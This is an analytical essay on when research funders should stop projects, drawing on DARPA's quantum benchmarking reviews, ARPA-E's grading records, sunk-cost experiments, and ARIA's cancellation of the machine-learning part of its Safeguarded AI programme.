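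The team has grown quickly, and by July 2025 it had 293 experts from 11 organizations besides DARPA, doing the work of 137.5 full-time staff, according to *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025). Its members come from Energy Department laboratories such as Los Alamos, military laboratories, and government-funded research centers such as the one at Johns Hopkins. Physicists examine the most doubtful parts of each design, systems engineers look for missing or badly connected parts, and a third group estimates what the machine's calculations would be worth. At Stage C, the experts can also work in a company's laboratories and test its components in their own.

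The reviewers keep their jobs at their home institutions and, according to Altepeter, have no financial stake in the result. DARPA also bars contractors from advising it while doing research for it. These rules make the reviewers independent of the companies but not of DARPA, which chooses them, pays them and decides what to do with their findings. The rules also can't remove every kind of bias, because few people understand a particular type of qubit, and many of them have probably spent years working on that type or a rival one.

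### Who has advanced

QBI grew out of a pilot program called Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC). In January 2023, DARPA chose Microsoft, PsiQuantum and Atom Computing for the pilot (DARPA, 2023). A fourth company, QC82, received a preliminary grant later that year. Only Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final phase, which Altepeter had not expected any company to reach. DARPA announced that phase in February 2025 and said it had the same technical goals as QBI's final stage (DARPA, 2025). DARPA now lists both companies in Stage C, although neither went through Stages A and B.

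DARPA selected 18 companies for Stage A of QBI in April 2025 and named 16 of them (DARPA, 2025). Google joined in September. On 6 November, DARPA advanced 11 companies to Stage B (*Stage B Selection*, 2025). On 7 October 2026, it moved four of those 11 (Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ) to Stage C, while the other seven remained in Stage B. Google was still in Stage A, a six-month stage, more than a year after joining. The French company Quandela, which joined in May 2026, was also in Stage A.

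Five of the 16 companies named in April 2025 have not appeared in Stage B: Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. They did not necessarily all fail, because DARPA announces a promotion only after signing a contract, companies move at different speeds, and a company may have withdrawn or merged with another. None of the 11 companies that entered Stage B has publicly failed it.

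### A fixed standard with some flexible parts

DARPA judges each company against the criteria it has published, not against the other companies. The stealth contest between Lockheed and Northrop had to have a loser, but QBI has no quota, so DARPA can pass several companies that use the same kind of qubit, or no companies at all. A contest would have produced a winner even if every design was hopeless, which would not have answered DARPA's question. Companies under review also have less reason not to help each other. Microsoft is giving Atom Computing error-correction codes and help with algorithms for Stage C, according to *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026).

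The standard is somewhat flexible. DARPA measures computational value in dollars but expects each company to propose its own way of calculating it. A company that expects to finish in 2036 may still apply if it explains what it will have done by 2033 and how it might speed up. A company whose machine would be useful only to the military may also apply. The government has discretion over which companies advance to the next stage.

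Money could also turn the review into a contest, because DARPA will have to rank the companies if Congress provides less than the agency needs. DARPA promises to evaluate every viable approach "for which there is available funding". In early 2025, Altepeter was planning for a program of "$1 billion-plus" and worried that too many companies would qualify. "We're definitely trying to eliminate companies," he said. Six companies at the Stage C maximum of $300 million each would cost $1.8 billion. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to Quantum Benchmarking Initiative's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that IonQ's agreement is worth up to $300 million, but that everything beyond the initial sum depends on future budgets.

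DARPA has become much more optimistic since the initiative began. In September 2024, it thought its team was unlikely to confirm that any design could meet the 2033 deadline. In March 2026, Micah Stoutimore, who was taking over from Altepeter, said that it "now seems likely that someone will" build a utility-scale machine by then (DARPA, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). The agency argues that because the companies face different obstacles, at least one will probably succeed.

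This optimism is compatible with long odds for every company. If *n* companies each have an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an 11 percent chance for each of the six companies in Stage C, the chance of at least one success is about 50 percent. The chances are not fully independent, however, because the companies share the risk that nobody will want the machine. For example, a much better method for simulating molecules on ordinary computers would reduce the value of all six designs.

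### Why Atom Computing came back

Atom Computing's qubits are neutral atoms held in arrays by light. It is the only company in Stage C that DARPA had previously passed over. On 14 December 2023, DARPA named Microsoft and PsiQuantum for the pilot's next phase in *Utility-Scale Quantum Program Advances Toward Prototyping* (2023), which did not mention Atom Computing or explain its absence. Some accounts date the company's departure from the pilot to January 2024, but that is when PsiQuantum announced its own promotion.

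In October 2023, during the review, Atom Computing announced an array with 1,180 qubits, among the most on any platform at the time. DARPA may have made a false stop, but a large array does not show that the company then had a workable design for a full machine, and Altepeter thought such achievements could mislead reviewers. The company has not yet shown a workable design at Stage C either. DARPA's decision also did not end the work, which Atom Computing continued without the pilot.

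Another reading is that the pilot and QBI applied different tests, and the company failed the first but passed the second. The pilot was looking for "underexplored" approaches that might work much sooner than people expected. Quantum Computing Report (2023) joked that developers of superconducting and ion-trap machines need not apply. QBI is open to any approach. Ivezic (2026) argues in *DARPA's Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders* that neutral atoms were already getting too much attention in 2023 to count as underexplored. That may have mattered, but DARPA had chosen Atom Computing for the pilot only eleven months before leaving it out. The two programs also defined a utility-scale machine the same way, and Atom Computing (2025) described QBI as an expansion of the pilot.

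The best evidence about the decision comes from Breaking Defense, which interviewed Altepeter in February 2025. It reported that the proposals from Atom Computing and QC82 had failed closer scrutiny and that both companies were welcome to try again. This suggests a technical judgment against the 2023 proposal.

Atom Computing then made progress relevant to that judgment when it and Microsoft entangled 24 logical qubits on its hardware in November 2024. A logical qubit is spread over several physical ones so that the machine can detect and correct errors, which any utility-scale design will probably need to do. The company entered Stage A five months later and has since advanced twice.

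Later progress is therefore the most likely explanation, and the change in entry rules may also have helped. Nothing DARPA or the company has published shows that the first decision was a false stop. DARPA could probably settle the question by comparing its 2023 assessment with its 2025 one item by item. If the team had marked down a part of the design that the company never changed, the first decision would look much worse.

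### What re-entry changes

Atom Computing could return without special permission because DARPA's 2024 rules allowed companies that had finished the pilot's first phase, and were no longer in it, to apply to QBI. The 2026 call is also open to companies whose earlier applications were unsuccessful, and DARPA asks them to describe their recent advances. In its question sheet for that call, DARPA asks former participants who never got beyond Stage A to contact the agency first.

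Reviewers can be stricter when a rejected company can try again, because a mistaken rejection does less harm. The company still loses time, however. Atom Computing spent about sixteen months outside DARPA's review and reached the final stage twenty months after Microsoft and PsiQuantum. A company can also return only if someone else pays for its work in the meantime. Altepeter told potential applicants that if they could build a machine only with DARPA's support, they were probably not ready for QBI. The same policy would be much harder on a university group that depends on a single grant.

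Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a false pass. If a weak design has a 20 percent chance of passing one review, it has a 36 percent chance of passing at least one of two independent reviews. DARPA can reduce this risk by keeping its earlier findings and requiring the company to answer them. Asking for recent advances partly does this.

### Rejections without public reasons

DARPA names the companies that advance but seldom explains why others have not. It may give feedback to an applicant whose summary it rejects, but does not promise to. Its reviewers cannot publish a company's private information unless both the company and DARPA agree.

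DARPA has a good reason for this secrecy, because companies are showing their designs to hundreds of outsiders, and few would do so if a bad review might reveal trade secrets to competitors. But if DARPA found a serious flaw in a design in 2023, another team may now be spending money to discover the same flaw. The agency could publish the number of designs that fell short on each broad subject, such as error models or supply chains. With only about twenty companies, some readers might guess which one had which problem, so DARPA would have to wait and combine results from several rounds.

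Secrecy also distorts what investors and the public hear, because companies are free to announce good news. IBM (2026) said that reaching Stage C "validates the strength" of its path to a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that keeps working despite errors in its parts. IonQ's chief executive called its selection a "significant vote of confidence". Prineha Narang, a quantum researcher, told Semafor that some investors had waited for the Stage B list before making offers (*DARPA new quantum program a game-changer for the tech*, 2025).

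### Reading a selection as proof

Microsoft has used its selection as scientific evidence more than any other company. Its design depends on topological qubits, which should make far fewer errors than other kinds if they exist as the company describes. In June 2026 the physicist Henry Legg argued in *Nature* that Microsoft had not demonstrated the basic physics for even one topological qubit. Microsoft published a detailed reply, and one of its scientists, Chetan Nayak, also pointed out that DARPA had examined the company's public and private results before moving it into the initiative's final phase.

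Ivezic calls this a category error: "Being admitted to the exam is not the same as passing it." DARPA may have advanced Microsoft because its experts found the private data convincing, or because they thought the design would be valuable enough to justify paying for a proper test if the physics turned out to be right. Outsiders can't tell which. Ivezic runs a quantum consulting firm and once worked at IBM, whose public results he rates above Microsoft's, but his point does not depend on that ranking. He wrote in August 2026, when Microsoft and PsiQuantum were the only companies in Stage C. IBM and IonQ have since joined them, so the final stage is no longer limited to companies with little public evidence.

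Selection is still some evidence that a company's approach is sound, since more than 50 experts spent two years reviewing Microsoft and PsiQuantum with access to material that critics have not seen. It would be stronger evidence if the review had rejected more companies. At least 11 of the 18 companies chosen for Stage A passed it, and the published lists show no failures in Stage B. Those two stages also concentrate on concepts and plans. Stoutimore describes Stage C as the point where "we begin moving from plans to proof", and the four newest entrants have only just reached it. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029. A company can pass without building the full machine, so DARPA's verdict will be a forecast until someone builds one and finds out whether its results are worth what it cost.

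## What project records and experiments show about stopping research early

Outsiders can seldom tell whether DARPA stops the right work, because very few researchers have seen its internal records. Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modeled on DARPA that began work in 2009. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied its proposals, quarterly grades and budget changes through 2015. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), which Goldstein and Kearney co-wrote, calls their study the only quantitative analysis of an ARPA agency's internal data.

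The records show how often ARPA-E cut projects short, but they cannot show how many of those projects would have succeeded with more time. The value of stopping early depends heavily on that number.

### When a review is worth holding

A hypothetical project has two phases. The first costs $2 million and the second costs $8 million. The project has a 10 percent chance of success, which would be worth $150 million. If the funder always pays for both phases, the average gain per project is 0.1 × $150 million − $10 million = $5 million.

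Now suppose the funder holds a review between the phases. It passes 80 percent of the projects that would succeed and 30 percent of those that would fail. Out of 100 projects, 10 would succeed and 90 would fail, so the review passes 8 good projects and 27 bad ones. The funder spends 200 on the first phases and 280 on the 35 second phases, and the 8 successes are worth 1,200. That leaves 720, or 7.2 per project. The review makes two false stops but saves the cost of the second phase on 63 projects that would have failed.

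If a less accurate review passes only half of the good projects and still passes 30 percent of the bad ones, the average gain falls to 2.9. That is less than the funder would gain by paying for every project without a review.

The general rule compares what a review saves with what it loses. Let *p* be the chance of success, *s* the share of good projects that pass, *f* the share of bad projects that pass, *C* the cost of phase two and *V* the value of success. Stopping a bad project saves *C*, so the average saving is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C*. Stopping a good one loses *V* but saves *C*, so the average loss is *p*(1 − *s*)(*V* − *C*). The review pays if

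(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* > *p*(1 − *s*)(*V* − *C*).

The cost of phase one doesn't appear, because the funder has already spent that money. In the example the left side is 5.04 and the right side is 14.2 × (1 − *s*), so the review breaks even when *s* is about 0.65. This means it can stop roughly a third of the good projects and still break even, provided that it also stops 70 percent of the bad ones.

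With the same numbers, the review is worth holding only if it stops bad projects at about twice the rate of good ones. If it can't tell them apart, it stops both at the same rate and loses money. The standard rises steeply with the value of success. If success were worth 1,500 instead of 150, the review would have to pass about 97 percent of the good projects. This is the best argument for leniency toward research with a small chance of an enormous payoff.

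The calculation treats the money saved as a gain in itself, but an agency with a fixed budget will spend it on something else. The table shows what a budget of 100 buys if many equally promising projects are waiting for funding.

| Policy | Projects begun | Expected successes | Value of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund every project to the end | 10 | 1.0 | 150 |
| Review that passes 80% of good projects | 21 | 1.7 | 250 |
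| Review that passes 50% of good projects | 22 | 1.1 | 164 |

Even the poor review is now better than no review, because it frees enough money to start twelve more projects. A funder with few other good ideas to support would not get this benefit. So before adopting a strict rule, a funder should ask what it would do with the money it frees, as well as how accurate its test is.

### How ARPA-E grades its projects

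Goldstein and Kearney first studied these records as consultants to a review of the agency, and much of the detail is in the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*. The average award was $2.3 million, and projects were planned to last between six months and four years. Each team agreed on its milestones with an ARPA-E program director, whose job is much like a DARPA program manager's.

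Every quarter the director met the team and graded its project on technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. Green meant the project was meeting its milestones, yellow meant it had missed some but could recover, and red meant it had missed significant go/no-go milestones and might not recover. Directors gave an overall green in 55 percent of quarters, yellow in 38 percent and red in 7 percent. The next table shows how the grades changed from quarter to quarter.

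| Grade this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red grade was serious, but about a third of red projects had a better grade three months later. ARPA-E had no rule requiring it to end a project after a certain number of red quarters, and some projects recovered from several in a row and ran for their full term. The National Academies defend this discretion, pointing out that if projects ended automatically after two consecutive reds, a team could lose its funding because its lead scientist was ill or had a family emergency. That is a fair objection to a rule with no exceptions, but a rule could allow for illness without leaving every other case to the director's judgment.

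ARPA-E ended 25 projects early. The Academies count 440 completed projects in one part of a chapter and 234 in another, so the share ended early could be anywhere from about 6 to 11 percent. Missed milestones were the most common reason, and 22 of the 25 projects were rated red when they ended. But 39 percent of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. Even using the smaller total, more than 70 percent of the projects ever rated red were not ended early.

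The grades are also less reliable than they look, because directors could change the milestones they were based on. A director might lower, postpone or drop an overly ambitious target after a team missed it, or make later targets harder for a team that was meeting its targets easily. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 percent had such changes in a quarter or more of the periods measured. These figures probably understate how often milestones changed, since the agency's database did not separately record changes to a milestone's target or date. A project could therefore go from red to green because the work had improved or because the director had changed its milestones.

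Much of this revision was surely sensible. A team that learns in its first year that a material will not work should not spend its second year pursuing a target for it. But nobody systematically recorded why each milestone changed, so outsiders cannot tell the sensible revisions from those that only spared a weak project from cancellation.

### Extensions were more common than cuts

Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E expanded project budgets and timelines more often than it cut them, adding $0.2 million and half a year on average. Projects with good grades tended to get more money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

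Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, treat these decisions as "real options", a finance term for the right to expand, shrink or abandon an investment as more information arrives. They found that staff changed timelines more than anything else. Staff also reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance, though their response was often milder than cancellation.

They also compared projects of similar final size. Projects that had reached that size because ARPA-E shortened them or reduced their budgets were less likely than the others to produce short-term research outputs. ARPA-E staff may have been good at spotting weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have reduced output, for example by ending the work just before a team was ready to publish. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows what the projects would have produced without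 the cuts.

To measure false stops directly, an agency would have to keep funding a random sample of the projects it had decided to end. Even a small sample would be informative, and the cost would be modest for awards of this size. But it would be awkward to explain to Congress why the agency was funding work its own staff considered hopeless.

Stating the criteria in advance also helps outsiders judge why a project was stopped. More recently, the Energy Department, acting outside ARPA-E, cancelled more than $700 million in grants that the Biden administration had awarded to battery companies and a glass manufacturer. A spokesman said that the projects had missed milestones and did not adequately advance the nation's energy needs. According to E&E News' *DOE cancels more than $700M in battery, manufacturing projects*, he did not specify which milestones, so outsiders can't tell how much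 the decision reflected performance and how much it reflected a change of policy.

### Taking the risk at the start

ARPA-E's willingness to cut projects matters more because its program directors may recommend proposals that outside experts scored low on a scale of 1 to 5. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals, of which the agency selected 31 percent. For each program, they compared the proposals selected with the same number of proposals with the highest average scores.

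Of the 165 completed projects studied, 55 percent would have missed that cutoff. Directors favored proposals that had at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and a bad score from another reviewer did little to deter them. They were also more likely to choose a proposal that reviewers had called "creative", even when its average score was no higher.

These lower-scoring projects did about as well as the others. Of all projects, 45 percent led to a publication, 42 percent to a patent application and 32 percent to some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. Low scorers were 5.5 percentage points less likely to publish and 2.6 points more likely to apply for a patent, and both differences could easily be chance. But the margins of error were roughly 15 points either way for publications and 23 for patents, so a substantial difference is still possible. Projects with one very low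 score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, which suggests that the harshest reviewers may sometimes have been right.

The result is a reason not to rely on a panel's average score in mid-project reviews. Expert scores may still be useful, since directors presumably chose low scorers for strengths that the scores had missed. Goldstein and Kearney also could not see what became of the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E turned down.

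Azoulay and colleagues argue that the two practices belong together, because an agency that funds controversial ideas can limit its losses by cutting those that perform badly. The argument is plausible, but its proponents are not fully independent. All four took part in the National Academies' review, and Kearney has since become an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

### What became of the companies

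Short-term outputs may be weak evidence of whether a technology will reach the market. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, by Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, followed 25 young companies that won awards in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, companies funded by another Energy Department office, and other clean-technology startups. The study covered 1,287 firms in all.

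The ARPA-E companies later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms, after adjusting for age, type of technology, earlier patents and earlier venture funding. They were not detectably more likely than similar firms to raise venture capital, survive, be bought or go public. They did better on these measures than applicants ARPA-E had rejected, but this could be because the awards helped or because the agency had picked stronger companies.

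With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a commercial benefit. Its estimate is compatible with ARPA-E companies raising anything from 30 percent less venture funding than similar firms to five times as much. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017) was more favorable, concluding that ARPA-E companies raise more private capital than other clean-energy startups and are especially likely to be among the top fundraisers. One possible reason for the difference is that 56 percent of the 2010 winners had already attracted venture capital before their awards, so a comparison that ignored this would overstate the agency's effect. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the 25-company study had left out startups that grew from university projects. Goldstein and her co-authors themselves warned that observational studies "cannot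 prove the effectiveness of any funding agency", as UMass Amherst reported.

The choice between these two measures matters for a kill criterion, because ARPA-E would have passed a test based on patents and might have failed one based on venture funding. Patents are also easier for an agency to encourage, since a director with power over a team's budget can urge it to file more.

### The programs DARPA began in fiscal 1991

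Nothing comparable exists for DARPA's own projects, but for *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies tried to find every program that began in fiscal 1991. It did this to include the failures, whereas most histories of DARPA start from famous successes. The institute identified 18 programs and interviewed their managers, contractors and military partners about ten years after the programs began.

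Twelve of the 18 programs, or 67 percent, had led to a product in a military system or a major development program. This surprised the researchers, who had expected about 25 percent based on earlier figures for DARPA's transitions, and they looked for explanations. Nine of the programs were unusually likely to succeed because they were either consortia that shared costs with industry or efforts designed specifically to get a technology into use. Of the other nine, five succeeded, or 56 percent. The researchers also suspected that they had searched more thoroughly than anyone before them, since their own earlier list of DARPA's successes in the 1990s had missed half of the twelve.

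There are reasons to discount the figure. DARPA paid for the study, 18 programs is a small sample, and the researchers excluded one program as atypical and may have overlooked others. They also found that the successes from 1991 had less impact on average than DARPA's other successes of the decade, which suggests the agency took fewer risks that year.

Of the six programs without a transition, one was still going and could still have succeeded. Three of the six had shown signs of trouble from the beginning, with no clear objective, no plan for handing over the results and little interest from the armed services. A reviewer could have noticed this in the first year, without waiting for a technical result. Another tried to develop a fuel cell for unmanned submarines, which DARPA and its industrial partners gave up on after about six years.

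A program on synthetic diamond, which carries heat away from electronics, failed for a reason that no technical test would have caught. It cut the price of the material from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but the services then found that they would have to redesign most of their existing systems to use it and decided that the benefit was not worth the expense.

The study also describes how work was nearly lost when DARPA ended SPEAKeasy, a military radio program, two and a half years early with no other sponsor ready to continue it. The program manager found the work a new home only through a chance opportunity. Several managers told the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies that companies and military partners hesitated to invest alongside DARPA because they doubted it would finish a program. A reputation for stopping early therefore hurts even programs that the agency intends to finish,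 since partners who expect a cancellation will put in less of their own money.

The 67 percent figure and the DARPA director's recent remark that some 70 percent of programs miss their metrics could both be right, because they describe different periods and measure different things. If so, many programs that miss their targets still produce something that somebody uses, and a rule that ended a program at its first missed target would wrongly stop many of them.

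### How a strict review changes what researchers try

The arithmetic above assumes that a review doesn't change the projects. The economist Gustavo Manso challenged that assumption in a 2011 model of how to motivate innovation. He distinguished exploitation, which improves on a known method, from exploration, which looks for a better one. According to a National Academies summary, short-term pay for performance and strict termination work well for exploitation, while exploration needs tolerance for failure and a long time horizon.

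An example much simpler than Manso's model shows why. A researcher has two rounds of work. An established method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 35 percent chance of always working and a 65 percent chance of never working. Using the established method twice produces one success on average. Trying the new method first, and going back to the established one if it fails, produces an average of 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes. Exploration is slightly better because a researcher whose first attempt fails knows to use the established method in the second round.

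If the funder ends the project after a failed first round, the established method produces 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes on average, and the new one only 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will choose the established method, so the strict rule discourages the better plan even before the funder stops any project.

This effect could cancel out the benefit of a fairly accurate review. In the earlier example, the good review raised the average gain from 5 to 7.2. If researchers responded by choosing safer subjects, and this lowered the value of a success from 150 to less than about 122, the average gain would fall below 5 even if the chance of success stayed the same. The loss would not appear in a strict agency's records, because they contain only the projects that researchers were willing to propose.

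Manso tested the idea with Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), which compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports "people, not projects" and lets scientists change direction freely. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually pay for a project whose aims the scientist defined beforehand. The researchers identified 73 life scientists whom Hughes had appointed from 1993 to 1995 and tracked their work through 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The Hughes scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified NIH-funded scientists.

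This is evidence against frequent, strict reviews, but it does not isolate their effect. Hughes scientists had both more freedom to change subject and more tolerance for early failure, and either could explain the result. They were also highly regarded before Hughes chose them, and matching them with other scientists on past publications can't fully account for the promise that a selection committee saw in them. Tolerance may also work better for people with outstanding records than for scientists in general.

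Azoulay and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Hughes study, do not think it discredits the ARPA approach. They argue that in an ARPA agency the program director does most of the exploring, by choosing the goal and funding several competing ways to reach it. A director with ten projects can let seven fail and still learn which approach works. On this view, the tolerance for failure that Manso recommends applies to the director rather than the researcher.

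That answers part of the objection, but the researcher in charge of one of the seven still has a reason to propose something safe. There is a hint in DARPA's history that this matters. Under Anthony Tether in the 2000s, the agency used more go/no-go milestones, which ended a project if the team missed them, and the share of its money going to university researchers fell by half. But Tether also moved DARPA toward applied military work, which could account for much of the fall.

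Azoulay and his colleagues say that the approach needs a mission with measurable goals and intermediate targets. They doubt that it would suit an effort such as the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize the understanding of the human brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding.

### Why people keep paying for failing projects

The case for strict rules rests partly on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on an aircraft that radar could not detect. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. Only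 10 of another 60 people said they would spend $1 million on such an aircraft when the company had not already invested in it. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since $1 million might finish a nearly complete aircraft but would not go far toward a new one.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is more directly relevant to research managers. Staw had 240 business students play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first decision themselves, while others were told that a predecessor had made it. When the chosen division then did badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice.

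That finding supports DARPA's practice of replacing its managers every few years, but ARPA-E's records do not show the same effect. About 70 percent of ARPA-E's projects changed program directors, and the National Academies report that these were no more or less likely to end early than the rest. Only 25 projects ended early, so a moderate difference would have been hard to detect. ARPA-E's directors may also have been less attached to their choices than Staw's students were, because they knew from the start that they would leave within a few years and they discussed their projects with colleagues who were free to criticize them.

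Neither experiment gave people a stopping rule in advance, so they help explain the problem but don't test that remedy. A written rule should help, because its author sets the standard before having a failing project to defend. But ARPA-E's milestones were also written before work began, and the directors who had agreed to them could change them later. A rule is more likely to last if changing it requires the consent of someone who did not choose the project, and if the original stays on file beside the new version.

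## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and its cancelled parts

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's version of DARPA. Parliament created it by statute. Its program directors, whose job is much like a DARPA program manager's, choose the outside teams it funds. Its chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS at DARPA.

In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort to give AI systems safety guarantees that a computer can check mathematically. The program is due to end in 2027. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, on which it had planned to spend £18 million, and it later redirected the applications part. Neither part had failed a test, and the main machine-learning work had not begun.

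### How the guarantee was supposed to work

David Dalrymple, the program's first director, started from a weakness in ordinary safety testing. Developers ask a model a limited set of questions, or have skilled people try to make it behave badly. Either method can reveal a problem, but finding none gives little assurance about untested situations. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a proof that the system would stay within agreed limits.

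One of the possible uses was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by AI assistants, write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the grid behaves and of what they are unsure about.
2. They write a specification, which states what harm the controller must avoid and how unlikely that harm has to be.
3. An AI system trains a controller and searches for a proof that it meets the specification under every starting condition the world model allows.
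4. A proof checker, a program simple enough for people to verify, accepts or rejects the proof. The operator deploys the controller only if the proof passes.

In Dalrymple's sample specification, the requirement is

*P*(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The comparison with doing nothing keeps the controller from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway.

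Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so nobody has to trust the AI system that searches for them. People do have to trust the world model, because the proof doesn't cover any way for the grid to fail that the engineers left out. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models and wanted software to watch for signs that the real grid was departing from its description.

More ambitiously, he also hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees of this kind. He thought such an agreement might hold if this approach could make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

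### Three areas and their milestones

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, and Dalrymple gave each a skeptical claim to challenge.

| Area | Claim to challenge | Published milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Full definition of the modeling language by September 2026; software finished by September 2027 |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | Applicants to propose their own |
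| Applications | Nobody would use such systems even if they existed | Two to four fields chosen by July 2026; products or pilot deployments by the end of 2027 |

The tools area opened with a £3.5 million call (ARIA, 2024), and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) lists another £14.2 million for its software. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams worked on the first phase of applications. The mathematicians working on theory had the loosest standard. They could change problems every quarter or even every month, and Dalrymple planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's results.

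ARIA split the machine-learning area into two phases. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued that April, offered as many as five teams a total of £1 million for three and a half months of planning. One nonprofit would then receive £18 million to do the work in 2026 and 2027. The work had four objectives: AI that could build world models, reason from them consistently, check plans against a safety specification, and train controllers with guarantees.

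ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call for the second phase, asked applicants for the larger award to write 30 to 50 pages, mostly about how their organization would govern and secure itself. ARIA wanted these safeguards because the abilities it sought to fund could also help people misuse AI. Applicants also needed other funders to conditionally promise at least £3.6 million.

### "What if we just stop it right now?"

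Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Around that time, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple dated 28 November, he mentioned to ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, that they would more likely than not choose no team. A dedicated machine-learning group now seemed much less valuable to him than when the program began. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

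Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed once he saw that they could. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive at the time, who said, "Great, let's do it."

Dalrymple's stated reason was that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had predicted. He now expected many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop to "come online soon by default". As evidence he cited METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not to any single release.

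The interview is ARIA's own account and leaves out the applicants' side. It doesn't make clear whether the deadline had already passed. By then, teams had probably done most of the work on their long proposals, and those outside the first phase had done it without ARIA's money. Dalrymple's twelve-month trend must have been partly visible in June, when ARIA invited the proposals. If ARIA had reviewed then whether the award was still needed, it could have spared the applicants a summer's work.

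Still, ARIA stopped before it had committed the £18 million, and it might have decided otherwise. Failure was only "more likely than not", so there was a real chance that the selection would have produced a winner, even though the director had lost faith in the purpose of the award. Dalrymple had designed the award, and it took a colleague with less invested in it to suggest stopping, which is consistent with Staw's experiment on business students.

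He also had less to lose than many managers in his position, because the £18 million, almost a third of the program's budget, went to the program's own tools area. A director who expects to lose the money may be slower to agree.

### A decision without a criterion

No published criterion required ARIA to stop. In the April call, ARIA had warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams", but only if it lacked confidence in all of them. Under the June call, proposals would be judged on the technical plan and team, the proposed organization, motivation and benefit to the UK, but not on whether general progress in AI had made the work unnecessary. The program's milestones could not have prompted the decision either, since the earliest one in the call was not due until May 2026.

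ARIA had nevertheless asked for almost exactly the information a criterion would have needed. Applicants had to propose a measure for each of the four objectives, report how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI as well as their own work.

Suppose an off-the-shelf model scores 20 out of 100 on one of these measures and a team promises to reach 80 by the end of 2027. The £18 million award would buy 60 points if general models are likely to stay near 20, but only 10 if they are likely to reach 70 without ARIA's help. ARIA could have announced in June that it would make no award if the expected gain fell below some minimum. Applicants would then have known the risk, and outsiders could have checked ARIA's reasoning.

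Such a rule would also have needed to put a value on a head start, since a team that reached 70 a year before everyone else might have been worth funding. But the winner would have had to recruit researchers and set up secure facilities before it could do much, and Dalrymple expected the general models soon.

METR's results are fairly indirect evidence for this decision because they concern software tasks in general. More relevant evidence was appearing at about the same time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for cybersecurity projects, cites a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues (2025) with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models wrote code and a proof that it met the specification for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that in 2026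 a team used a general-purpose model with no special training in proofs to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

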